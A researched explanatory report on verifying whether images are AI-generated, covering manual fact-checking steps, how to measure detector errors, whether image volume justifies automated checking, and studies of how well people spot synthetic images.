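# Checking Images for AI Generation at Scale: Human Verification, Automated Detectors and Their Limits

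## What verifying an image involves

Verifying an image means establishing whether it is what the person showing it says it is. Reporters and fact-checkers do this before they publish a stranger's photograph, and courts, banks and human rights investigators do it to their own standards of proof. For most of the history of social media, the usual problem was a real photograph that someone had retouched or presented with a false story. Image generators, AI programs that produce a picture from a written description, have added pictures of scenes that no camera recorded, many of which pass for photographs. People can now make such pictures faster than other people can examine them, so a common argument is that software must do part of the checking. This software, called a detector, estimates from the image itself whether AI made or altered it.

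Checking whether an image is real means answering several questions, and how much of that work a detector can take over depends on what those questions are.

### Four questions

Verifying an image involves checking whether AI made it, whether somebody altered a photograph, and whether the picture shows what the caption says. It also involves tracing where the file came from, meaning who made it, with what, and who has handled it since.

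A detector can help show whether AI made the image and, less reliably, whether somebody altered it. *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*, written by two researchers at the human rights organisation WITNESS and published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), warns that a tool built to find AI content may miss changes made with ordinary editing software. A detector cannot help check the caption or the history of the file.

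Whether an image is AI-generated, whether the situation it depicts is real, and whether its caption is accurate are separate questions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,174 images for *EviScene* and labelled each by whether outside evidence supports the situation it depicts. Some of the images labelled "supported" are AI-generated pictures of things that really happened. An unaltered photograph can also have a caption that is wrong in every detail.

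The file's history is also a separate question. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on the risks of recent image generators, relies on provenance records to establish that history and on independent sources to confirm the depicted event. Provenance records are signed information attached to a file about how someone made and edited it. The paper also says that what needs checking depends on the claim: a newsroom has to confirm the event, a bank the payment instructions, and a hospital the patient record.

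### Kinds of image

A synthetic image is one that an AI model generated entirely. In October 2026, after riots in Paris, an account on X posted a picture of an elderly couple in their underwear, supposedly after rioters had robbed and stripped them. The fact-checking site Lead Stories, in *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026), ran the picture through two verification tools. One detected a watermark, a hidden signal that a generator adds to its images so that software can recognise them, and the other identified the picture as made with OpenAI's tools. These results established that the picture was AI-generated, but not whether the robbery happened. A commentator on French television had reported such an attack based on a police message, but Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) found no official confirmation.

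An AI-edited image is a photograph that an AI tool has partly changed, and the change can be trivial or can reverse the picture's meaning. In November 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna posted a photo of himself and his father watching football, and OpenAI's tool detected a watermark in that photo too. Khanna explained that he had used AI to blur some family photos for privacy, and posted the original with those photos blocked out. The tool detected no watermark in that version, according to Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026). Khanna's edit was cosmetic, but in January 2026 the White House changed the meaning of a photograph of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong under arrest by editing it to show her in tears. The homeland security secretary's account had already posted the original (Huamani, *The White House vows ‘the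 memes will continue’*, 2026), so anyone could compare the two.

A miscaptioned image is a genuine photograph presented with a false date, place or description. Barot's *Verifying Images*, a handbook chapter on BBC practice, describes an example from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when many people on Twitter shared a month-old photograph of soldiers guarding the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier as if it had been taken during the storm. Miscaptioning needs no skill or software, which probably explains why it was so common for so long. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of fact-checked misinformation, found that simple methods, above all false context, still made up the majority when its data collection ended in November 2023, though AI images were increasing by then.

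In the remaining case, an image is genuine and shows what it is said to show, but people may still disbelieve it. After US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that later verification confirmed the photograph was authentic.

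### Checking by hand

In manual verification, a person checks an image's content, source, place, date and history. The routine is older than image generators and has changed little. *Verifying Online Information*, a guide that the training organisation First Draft last updated in October 2019, divides it into five checks: provenance, source, date, location and motivation. Reuters (2026) described largely the same steps in August 2026, with AI detection tools added. Before starting these checks, a person can, with little effort, look for other reports of the event. If a video is said to show chaos at Chicago's O'Hare airport, for example, they can look for reports of problems there.

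The checker then looks for earlier copies. A reverse image search takes a picture instead of words and returns matching or similar pictures from the web. It takes moments and little training, and *Image, Tell me your story!* (2024), a paper on automating such checks, describes it as the fact-checker's main tool for provenance. It helps to try more than one engine. In First Draft's comparison, TinEye could sort results by date but had a smaller database, while Yandex was useful for faces and mirrored copies. Barot advises that the copy with the highest resolution usually leads to the original source. A copy older than the supposed event disproves the caption. An empty result tells the checker much less, because neither a newly taken photograph nor a newly generated image has earlier copies.

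Finding the place, or geolocation, is slower and depends far more on the person doing it. The checker picks out shop signs, number plates, road markings, hills and rooflines, and looks for the same combination on maps, satellite images and street-level photographs. One feature is rarely enough. In First Draft's example, an area code on a billboard narrows the search, and a mast on a hill and an oddly shaped roof may then pin down the place. Some pictures offer few clues. The footage in Full Fact's *From London to Java* (2025) was captioned as London, but its background showed only the end of a wall, some trees and a few blurry buildings. War and storms can also change a landscape faster than satellite images are updated.

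AI models can suggest locations, with mixed results. The journalism institute Poynter (2026) cites a test of 24 language models by the investigative group Bellingcat. Google's AI Mode did best, but the testers still wanted a person to check the answer. The photograph of the Minab graves shows why this check is needed, because Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok reportedly misidentified it as a disaster in Turkey or Indonesia, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*. Researchers confirmed the Minab location by comparing the photograph with satellite imagery.

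Once checkers know the place, they can test the date and hour more easily. Archived weather reports show whether it rained there that day. The direction of shadows gives the time of day, and the website SunCalc shows the angle of the sun for a given place and date. Vegetation can indicate the season. In a guide for GIJN, the Dutch verification trainer Henk van Ess describes a video that supposedly showed a summer missile strike on Tehran's Evin Prison, although the shrubs in it were leafless. Somebody had generated it with AI from a 2023 photograph. Checkers can look up the weather in minutes, but they need experience to notice details like the shrubs.

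Metadata would make verification faster if it were available more often. A digital camera writes the date, time, device and sometimes the coordinates into the file. But most social media platforms strip this information from uploaded pictures, the camera's clock may be wrong, and a determined forger can change the record. So the checker usually needs the original file, which means finding the person who took the photograph.

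The person who took an image is often not the one who posted it. Barot advises asking the uploader directly whether they took it, and then asking where they were, when they arrived and what they could see. In the BBC's experience, people who were really there answer in visual detail, often in the present tense, so vague answers are a reason for caution. It also helps to ask for other pictures from the same moment, because few people at a newsworthy event take only one. This isn't technically hard, but the checker has to wait for a reply that may never come and, if the source is somewhere dangerous, consider whether it is safe for them to talk at all.

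Last, the checker looks for visual faults. Six fingers, fused hands and gibberish on protest signs used to be a quick way to catch a synthetic image, but developers have since improved their models on these points. Van Ess writes that by 2025 the major generators drew anatomically correct hands and some produced flawless lettering, and Reuters describes odd fingers and unreadable text as giveaways of the past. A normal hand was never good evidence that an image came from a camera, yet van Ess watched an experienced fact-checker declare a synthetic image authentic because its hand had the right number of fingers.

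Van Ess puts more weight on geometry. In a real photograph, parallel lines on a building, such as its roofline and rows of windows, run towards a common vanishing point, and shadows in sunlight are consistent with a single light source. A checker can test both by drawing lines over the picture. People need some practice to apply these tests without mistaking real photographs for generated ones. Nobody knows whether generators will keep failing them.

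First Draft says that verifying an image often takes minutes but is sometimes a long dead end, and that checkers have to learn when to give up. Van Ess sorts his own tests into 30-second, five-minute and deep versions, the deepest of which involve outside experts. Verification also takes skill. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, Browne says he has seen people in major international newsrooms reach wrong conclusions because they did not fully understand the methods, and he recommends checking one's work with experienced colleagues.

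Detectors are one of several tools in this routine. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that offers synthetic image detection alongside a magnifier, metadata retrieval, forensic analysis, text recognition, geolocation and provenance records. Fact-checkers have differed on whether to use detectors. The charity Full Fact called them unreliable in its April 2025 guide, *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, and said it did not routinely use them. Reuters now runs every picture it verifies through several detectors, but says its team sometimes cannot draw a firm conclusion from the results.

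### How to measure a detector's errors

An unreliable detector may miss AI images or flag genuine photographs as AI-generated, and a single percentage can hide either fault. Suppose a picture desk receives 100 images, of which 10 are AI-generated and 90 are genuine photographs. The prevalence, or share of AI images in the set, is 10%.

The detector gives each image a score, say between 0 and 1, and the desk chooses a threshold above which it flags an image. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that AI made the picture. The WITNESS researchers point out that users can hardly interpret such scores without knowing what the developers trained the detector on and when they last updated it.

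With the threshold at 0.5, suppose the desk flags 8 of the 10 synthetic images and, wrongly, 9 of the 90 photographs. The measures are then:

- Recall, the share of AI images that the desk flags: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- False positive rate, the share of genuine photographs that it wrongly flags: 9 out of 90, or 10%.
- Precision, the share of flagged images that really are AI images: 8 out of 17, or 47%.
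- Accuracy, the share of all 100 images that it sorts correctly: 8 plus 81, or 89%.
- Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of photographs correctly accepted: the average of 80% and 90%, or 85%. Guessing gives 50%.

The detector wrongly flags only one real photograph in ten, but there are nine times as many photographs as synthetic images, so more than half of its flags are wrong. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, therefore depends on how common synthetic images are as well as on the detector.

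Suppose the desk raises the threshold to 0.9 to reduce false alarms. The detector then flags 3 of the synthetic images and 1 photograph. The table compares the two settings with a baseline that never flags anything.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images flagged, of 10 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Photographs flagged, of 90 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Recall | 80% | 30% | 0% |
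| False positive rate | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Precision | 47% | 75% | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 64% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 92% | 90% |

Accuracy rises from 89% to 92%, although the desk misses seven out of ten fakes. Even the useless program scores 90%. When fakes are rare, nearly all correct answers come from accepting real photographs, so a tool can have high accuracy and catch almost no fakes. Balanced accuracy, which gives fakes and real photographs equal weight, falls from 85% to 64%.

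The same distortion appears in real tests, and it can run in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues tested systems on 1,527 images, about three quarters of which showed something that the evidence refutes. Using visual inspection alone, without searches, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 96.5% of those but accepted only 28.7% of the images that the evidence supports. Its plain accuracy works out to about 80% because of the mix of images in the test, while its balanced accuracy was 62.6%.

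## The volume argument, premise by premise

The case for letting software check images usually starts from numbers. Written out, it goes:

1. AI images arrive faster than people can check them.
2. The number of checks that people can make cannot grow to match.
3. A late check does much less good than a prompt one.
4. Therefore software has to do some of the checking.

These premises concern quantity and time, not how well software checks images. The word "arrive" is important because an AI image can be generated without reaching anyone who has to check it. Someone who generates a birthday card on a phone adds to the number of AI images in the world, but nobody at a newspaper or a bank has to decide whether the card is real.

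### How many images people generate

In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that people had made more than 50 billion images with Nano Banana, the company's family of models for generating and editing pictures. The first of these models came out in August 2025, according to Raisinghani (2026) in *Nano Banana 2*, so the average over about nine months is roughly 185 million images a day. The daily rate rose over that period. The total in Digital Camera World's *Nano Banana has generated 5 billion images in two months* works out to some 85 million a day, and the remaining 45 billion, made over about seven months, average more than 200 million a day.

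A narrower figure covers Nano Banana Pro, a more capable version that Google announced in November 2025. Users made over a billion images with it in 53 days, or about 18.9 million a day, according to Android Central's *Google's Nano Banana Pro hits key milestone*. That count covers only the Gemini app. According to 9to5Google's *The Gemini app has generated 1 billion Nano Banana Pro images*, people without a subscription could make only three of these images a day, so the total would presumably have been higher without the limit.

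Google also counts the files it has marked with SynthID, its watermark. PPC Land gives a total of more than 10 billion pieces of content in May 2025. A year later, Pichai's figure was over 100 billion images and videos. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that the total had passed 180 billion by October 7, 2026.

| What Google counted | Total | Period | Average per day |
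|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro images in the Gemini app | over 1 billion | first 53 days | about 18.9 million |
| Images from all Nano Banana models | over 50 billion | August 2025 to May 2026 | about 185 million |
| Images and videos newly watermarked | about 80 billion | May 19 to October 7, 2026 | about 570 million |

These are Google's own round numbers, and the company has an interest in showing that its products are popular. The rows overlap, and the last one includes videos and photographs that somebody only edited, but the totals leave out generators from many other companies. An error of a factor of two or three in either direction would not change the result of the comparison with human checkers.

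### How many checks people can make

The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre, keeps a census of the world's fact-checking projects. On June 1, 2026, it listed 437 active projects in 116 countries, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. During 2025, 10 projects started and more than 30 stopped posting. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports that closures had never before outnumbered launches by three to one. One of the closures was at *The Washington Post*, where the fact-checker Glenn Kessler took a buyout and the paper dropped a column it had published for almost 20 years.

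Most of these organisations are small. The International Fact-Checking Network, based at the Poynter Institute, surveyed 141 of its members in February 2026 about the previous year. According to its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% of them have ten or fewer full-time staff, and more than a third have no more than five. During 2025, 38.3% cut staff and 23.4% added some. Yet the share with ten or fewer was down from 73.7% a year earlier, and the share with more than 30 had doubled. Some small organisations may have closed or not responded, which would raise the average size of respondents even as the profession shrank.

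Money is the main reason. In the same survey, 89.1% of respondents named funding among their biggest challenges, and 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended its US fact-checking programme in early 2025, but its programme elsewhere still supplied about a third of respondents' revenue on average that year.

Fact-checking capacity can grow. There were about 180 fact-checking projects at the end of 2016, and the number more than doubled over the next decade. It is now falling because funders have withdrawn, though they could return. But even when the number of projects was rising, it grew much more slowly than Google's watermark total, which rose about tenfold in one year.

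To estimate the gap roughly, suppose that each project completes ten image checks a day, since the time per check varies too much for a reliable average. That figure is probably generous for a team of five that also has to write up its findings and check claims without pictures, such as politicians' statements and health rumours.

437 projects × 10 checks = 4,370 checks a day

Nano Banana Pro alone generates 18.9 million images a day, about 4,300 for every check by the world's fact-checkers. At that rate, they would need nearly twelve years to check one day's output. For all Nano Banana models together, the ratio is about 42,000 images to one check.

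The result hardly depends on the assumption. If every project had ten people who did nothing but five-minute checks for eight hours a day, each person would complete 96 a day. Together they would complete about 420,000, still only 2% of the images from Nano Banana Pro. The census also leaves out people who verify images in other jobs, such as bank staff, forensic experts and platform moderators. If including them raised the original 4,370 checks a hundredfold, the share would again be about 2%. Nobody could hire enough people to check every image that generators produce.

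### What a late check achieves

X's Community Notes system gives some idea of how long checking takes in practice. Volunteers write a note under a post they think is misleading, and other volunteers rate it. The note stays in a holding state until enough raters who differ politically agree that it is helpful or that it is not.

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected about 1.8 million notes, written between January 2021 and January 2026, that called a post misleading. They searched for notes that mentioned a picture or video, using words such as "photo" and "footage". They then retrieved the posts that neither X nor the author had removed. This gave 66,135 pairs of a note and a post with an image, and 86,131 with a video. The researchers sorted the pairs into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated by combining keywords in the notes with classifications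 by Gemma 3, a model that takes images as well as text. They also labelled 600 pairs by hand. For images, the hand labels matched the automatic ones in 91% to 95% of cases, depending on the category.

The median wait before a volunteer wrote a first note proposing a correction was 11.7 hours for AI images, compared with 9.4 hours for miscaptioned images and 8.5 hours for edited ones. Other volunteers then had to rate the note.

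Raters reached consensus on a note for only 30.5% of posts with AI images, and that consensus could be that the note was unhelpful. They found 69.4% of the notes on AI images helpful. Together, these figures suggest that about a fifth of the posts received a correction that raters endorsed, though this is only an estimate because one figure counts posts and the other counts notes. The data omit posts on which nobody wrote a note, so the success rate for all misleading AI images must be lower. But some users may delete a post when a note appears under it, and the data omit those successes too.

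Meanwhile, some of these posts reach a lot of people. Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its reposts, likes and replies together put it in the top 1% for that month. For each kind of image they then calculated:

virality share = share of that kind among viral posts ÷ share of that kind among all posts in the collection

A value of 1 means that a kind of image goes viral in proportion to its share of the collection. AI images averaged 1.56, edited images 1.02 and miscaptioned images 0.91. If AI images made up 16% of one month's collection, a value of 1.56 would mean they made up about 25% of that month's viral posts. The comparison includes only posts that attracted notes, so it does not show that AI images outperform ordinary photographs on X. The top 1% of the image collection is also only about 20 posts a month, and the monthly values vary a lot, although AI images were over-represented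 in most months.

AI images also got fewer reposts and replies, relative to their likes, than miscaptioned images did. This might help explain the slower notes, because volunteers have fewer arguments to notice when people like a post and scroll past, but the study did not test that.

Chrysidis and colleagues cite two earlier results relevant to how much this delay matters. In internal tests during the pilot of Community Notes, people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post. After X made the system available to everyone, Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no significant drop in engagement with such posts, probably because the notes came too late. That explanation is an inference, since a note that few people see could fail for other reasons. Still, both results are consistent with a correction having some effect on those who see it, but appearing after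 most people have already seen the post.

Delay is harmful on social media because images are published before they are checked. Elsewhere, checking often comes first. An insurer can hold a payment until it has examined the photographs of the damaged car, and a court can adjourn. An investigator documenting an air strike may still find a reliable answer useful after three months. For these users, a slow check is expensive or annoying, but it provides most of the benefit of a fast one.

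### How many images need a check

The calculation above compared the number of checks with the number of images generated. That comparison is the easiest part of the volume argument to attack, because most generated images are probably never offered as evidence.

In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Google researchers Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Nano Banana conversations from early 2026 to see what people ask for. They used software that summarised groups of similar requests, so no person saw a prompt or a picture. The groups include floor plans, restaurant menus, team logos, worksheets, diagrams of organic molecules, whimsical cats, and photographs turned into oil paintings. Few people would need to verify these. Many of the images are also drafts. The conversations average about two and a half prompts, and some users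 threw away a picture and tried again with nearly the same words.

The share of deceptive images cannot be estimated from this study. The researchers kept only conversations that clearly fitted one of five categories, such as marketing or education, and in the social category they kept only groups that matched known trends. They also could not see whether anybody shared a picture, or with what caption. Some of the groups that sound harmless contain images that could mislead people in some settings. Fake screenshots of football broadcasts with particular fans in the crowd are a joke among friends but could also be used as a false alibi. Another group consists of realistic pictures of bags for online shops, which customers may well take as evidence of what the bags look like.

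A better measure would be the number of images that someone has reason to doubt. Google's watermark checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day, according to Constantin, each from a person who wanted to know about a particular file. The request count is an imperfect measure because several people may ask about the same picture, the requests may include video and audio, and many people with doubts will not know the tool exists.

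Another measure is the number of AI images that misled people, or at least looked misleading enough for a volunteer on X to write a note. Chrysidis and colleagues found 5,520 of them in 2025, or about 15 a day. The table compares all of these measures with the 4,370 daily checks.

| What one counts | Images or requests per day | Per available check |
|---|---|---|
| All Nano Banana images | about 185 million | about 42,000 |
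| Nano Banana Pro images | about 18.9 million | about 4,300 |
| Requests to Google's watermark checks | over 1 million | about 230 |
| AI images with a note on X in 2025 | about 15 | 0.003 |

At the bottom row's count, two projects could check the whole day's list. That count is certainly too low, because it covers one platform, leaves out posts that have disappeared and includes only images that a volunteer noticed. If the true number were a hundred times higher, 1,500 AI images a day would need a check, which fact-checkers could still just about manage. But AI images made up only about a sixth of the noted images in the whole collection. If the same proportion held, there would be more than 9,000 misleading images of all kinds a day, and fact-checkers could examine fewer than half.

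The outcome here depends on the assumptions, whereas they made no difference in the comparison with total production. So the 50 billion figure, though reliable, is mostly irrelevant to the case for automation. The relevant number is how many images would lead someone to a wrong decision if left unchecked, and nobody has measured that.

### Copies, crowds and captions

Misleading pictures tend to circulate in many copies, and one check can cover them all. Once somebody had dated the Hurricane Sandy photograph of the Tomb guards, nobody else needed to repeat the work. Fact-checkers sometimes duplicate each other's work. For example, Lead Stories and Full Fact both examined the picture of the elderly French couple. But 81% of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey collaborated with other fact-checkers in 2025, which should reduce this duplication.

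Software can find the copies, and this is much less contentious than using it to detect AI, because a program that matches a picture to one a person has already checked does not have to judge whether the picture is real. AI generation makes matching less effective, because someone who wants to spread a false story can generate 50 pictures of the same invented scene, none of them a copy of another. Each picture then needs its own check, or at least a person who recognises the story.

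Crowds help less than one might expect. The Community Notes collection contains 1.8 million notes from five years, or about 1,000 a day. About 36 a day were about images and on posts that were still online. Chrysidis and colleagues cite Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2025), who found that the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 58% of notes, and that only around 11.5% of proposed notes reached the consensus needed for publication. Lack of agreement among raters limits the system at least as much as the number of volunteers does, and recruiting more volunteers would not necessarily produce more agreement.

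Volunteers who had more to check than they could handle, or who weren't sure about an image, had already started to automate part of the job. About 9.5% of the notes on AI images named a particular AI system. Across all the notes on images, contributors named xAI's chatbot Grok most often, and many of these mentions were links to a chatbot's answer about the picture.

The mix of images also affects what sort of software would help. Of the noted images in the collection, 60.2% were miscaptioned, 23.3% edited and 16.3% AI-generated. Among videos, the miscaptioned share was higher, at 75.6%. Even a perfect AI detector would pass a miscaptioned photograph as genuine, and some users would take that as confirmation of the caption. So even if volume makes automation necessary, an AI detector addresses a minority of the misleading images that people on X identified. Reverse image search is better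 suited to miscaptioned images, which are the majority.

The proportions are changing, however. The 16.3% is an average over the whole collection, and the number of noted AI images rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 3,822 in 2024 and 5,520 in 2025. Chrysidis and colleagues observe that surges often followed the release of new generators, including Nano Banana Pro. Miscaptioned photographs were still the largest group, and there is no obvious reason why better image generators would eliminate them.

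Some of the rise may also reflect more suspicion. As people hear more about AI images, they look for them more. The sorting relied partly on the notes' text, so a note that wrongly labeled a photograph AI-generated could add to the count.

### Who has to check everything

The volume argument is strongest for an organisation that cannot choose which images to examine. Suppose a service receives a million pictures a day and has to decide about each before it appears. At five minutes per picture, checking them would take about 83,000 hours a day, or some 10,400 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. At 30 seconds per picture, it would take about 1,040 people, which a very large company could pay for. But 30 seconds is too short to find a location or question a witness, and the checkers would spend nearly all their time on ordinary personal pictures. Software is the only practical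 way to do a first pass at this scale, and some services already use it for that.

The same reasoning applies to an insurer or a bank, even though it receives far fewer images. A fraudulent claim looks like any other and does not go viral first, so the company has no public signal of which photographs deserve a closer look. It can wait longer than a social platform, but it still has to consider every file. The strength of the argument then depends on how many claims come in per available employee, and a small insurer's staff might manage to check them all.

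The argument is much weaker for a newsroom. Editors choose a few images that their readers are seeing or that they would like to publish, so they do not have to rule on 185 million a day. The viral posts in the Community Notes collection amount to about 20 images a month, perhaps five of them AI-generated. One project doing ten checks a day would get through a month's worth in two days. The main constraints on a newsroom are how hard each picture is to check and how soon it needs an answer. It may have good reasons to run a detector, such as getting a quick first indication while a reporter tries to reach the person who posted the picture, but those reasons would be the same if people generated a hundred times fewer images.

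Volume does matter earlier, when a newsroom has to find the pictures worth checking. A false image in the top 1% of posts has already spread, and spotting it sooner means watching many more posts, most of which will never spread widely. Software can do that watching, but a rapid rise in likes and reposts may be a more useful signal at this stage than an estimate of whether AI made the picture.

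## How well people can spot AI-generated images

The volume argument assumes that human checks are reliable but slow. If people cannot tell synthetic images from photographs, adding more reviewers would not solve the problem. Researchers test this by showing people a mix of both and asking which is which. In four recent tests, average accuracy ranged from 54% to 85%, where guessing gives 50%. Participants could only look at the images, and could not search for earlier copies, contact the photographer or carry out the other steps of manual verification.

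### Four tests

In the first week of August 2024, 12,500 people completed an online quiz by Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, judging 15 images per game. According to *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), they got 62% of about 287,000 judgements right. The quiz mixed easy and difficult images to represent typical AI output. Players did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes. They did worse than guessing on photographs in which AI had replaced a single object, and on faces from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator that produces very realistic faces.

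Roca and colleagues also report that a detector their team was developing was right more than 95% of the time on both real and AI images. They do not say whether they tested it on the quiz pictures, so this figure may not be comparable with people's quiz scores.

People scored higher in a test that Northwestern University ran from February to June 2024. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports that 37,568 visitors to a website correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs. The true averages were higher, because the researchers left out images that more than 90% of people got right. Among visitors who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing.

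The lowest score comes from a small experiment in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025). Pavão recruited 165 people, mostly through personal and professional networks, and showed them pictures of men and women. The participants were right 53.8% of the time.

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports the highest average accuracy, 85.2%. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits, half of them AI-generated.

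| Study | Generators | How the researchers chose the AI images | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6, Stable Diffusion and others | A mix of easy and difficult images | 62% |
| Kamali and colleagues | Midjourney 5 and 6, Firefly, Stable Diffusion | 450 of the most realistic from over 3,000 | 76% of AI images, 74% of photographs |
| Pavão | Midjourney 7 | The most realistic of several attempts | 54% |
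| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 | Copies of 70 photographs by each generator | 85% |

### Why the scores differ

Some of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the images. Kamali and colleagues measured this by rerunning the prompts for 39 of their hand-picked images and keeping all 482 results. The hand-picked images fooled more people than 84% of the new ones did. Pavão also picked the most convincing results, and argues that people who share AI pictures do the same. That is a fair point about deception, since a forger needs only one good picture. Kim and Kim describe no such selection. They had each generator write a prompt to recreate a photograph it was given, then used that prompt.

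Selection cannot be the whole explanation, because people did better on Northwestern's hand-picked images than on Microsoft's mixture. The subjects of the pictures probably also matter, since all the Northwestern images show people, whereas Microsoft's included the landscapes and partly edited photographs that players found difficult.

Accuracy also depends on the generator. On phones, Kim and Kim's participants recognised 88.3% of the portraits from Google's Imagen 3 but only 79.9% of those from ChatGPT-4o. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that US adults recognised about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but 54% of those from models released since 2025. Kim and Kim's participants scored much higher on portraits made in July 2025, so a recent date alone does not make an image hard to recognise.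 But those portraits were made before Google released the first Nano Banana model, and none of the four tests in the table includes images from that family.

People judge images more accurately when they look for longer, but the gains diminish. Kamali and colleagues randomly varied how long each picture stayed on screen. Accuracy on AI images rose from 72% at one second to 77% at five, 80% at ten and 82% at twenty. Accuracy on photographs also rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds, but then levelled off. A photograph rarely contains anything that proves it is real, so looking longer helps less.

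The extra time helped most with objects that could not work, such as a tennis racket with slack strings. Accuracy on images with such faults rose by 18 percentage points between one second and unlimited viewing, compared with 11 points for faults in anatomy or style. But when people explained their answers, they mentioned anatomy far more often than objects. People in Pavão's experiment also did better when they took longer, but he did not assign the times, so the slower people may just have been more careful. Time does not explain the gap between the studies, because Kim and Kim's participants spent only about three seconds on each AI portrait, while Pavão's spent an average of 7.3 seconds per image.

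Accuracy also varied between participants. In Kim and Kim's study, accuracy on phones fell by about 0.6 points for each year of age, or 24 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. On computers, the drop between those ages was only about 9 points, although few older people used one. People who were more confident in their ability to spot AI images did better on average. Participants had found the quiz through online communities and social media, so the 85% may not apply to the general public or to a team of paid reviewers.

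Of the images that Microsoft's players saw, 68% were AI-generated, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have beaten the average player. The players' balanced accuracy was about 61%.

### Ability and bias

Someone who answers "AI" for every image has a strong bias and no ability to tell AI images from photographs. Most people have some bias and some ability, and an accuracy figure for AI images alone does not separate the two. The table shows three imaginary reviewers who each judge 50 AI images and 50 photographs.

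| | Suspicious reviewer | Trusting reviewer | Discerning reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images flagged, of 50 | 40 | 10 | 35 |
| Photographs flagged, of 50 | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Recall | 80% | 20% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Bias (c) | −0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |

The suspicious reviewer catches the most fakes but is no better than a coin at telling them from photographs. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory:

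d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about 0.52 and 80% becomes about 0.84. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell AI images from real ones. A negative c means they lean towards answering "AI", and a positive c means they lean towards "real".

Epoch AI found that people recognised 54% of recent AI images. That is no better than guessing if the same people also flag about 54% of photographs as AI-generated, but if they flag only 20%, they can tell the two apart fairly well.

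Whether people lean towards calling images real or fake varies between studies. Kamali and colleagues found that people began by calling 63% of images fake, but this bias shrank after a few pictures. In Pavão's test, people leaned slightly towards "real". Three real photographs in Microsoft's quiz each fooled more than 80% of players, a higher share than any AI image did. Only 12.6% of players accepted a photograph of US troops in Afghanistan as real, the lowest share for any of the three. Its colours were unusual, and the fast shutter had frozen a helicopter's rotor blades.

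People can also score below chance. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested viewers on portraits made by StyleGAN3, a GAN. Typical viewers flagged only 31% of the synthetic faces, and their average d′ and c imply that they flagged about 46% of the real ones. They had noticed a difference between the two kinds of face but mistook which was which. In a second experiment, viewers had to pick the synthetic face from a pair containing one real and one synthetic face, so a tendency to answer "real" could not affect the result. They chose correctly 42% of the time.

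### What training and expertise add

Gray and colleagues then gave other participants about five minutes of training. They pointed out flaws in synthetic faces, such as an odd hairline or a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and gave feedback on ten practice faces. Typical viewers who had been trained identified 51% of the synthetic faces, compared with 31% for the untrained. But the trained viewers' d′ was close to zero, so they must have flagged about half of the real faces as well. Training had only raised their performance from below chance to roughly chance.

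The study also included super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. Without training, they performed at chance, with a recall of 41%. With five minutes of training, their recall was 64% and their d′ was 0.74, while their false positive rate stayed at a little over a third. The training therefore gave super-recognisers a useful skill, but only brought typical viewers up to chance.

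Other researchers have had better results with typical viewers by teaching them to judge the whole face. StyleGAN faces tend to be more symmetrical and better proportioned than real ones, and untrained people take this as a sign that a face is human. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) drew people's attention to such qualities. All 45 participants improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled, so it must have started at around half or lower. Researchers in Canada replicated the result. According to the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), the team does not yet know whether the skill transfers to faces from other generators.

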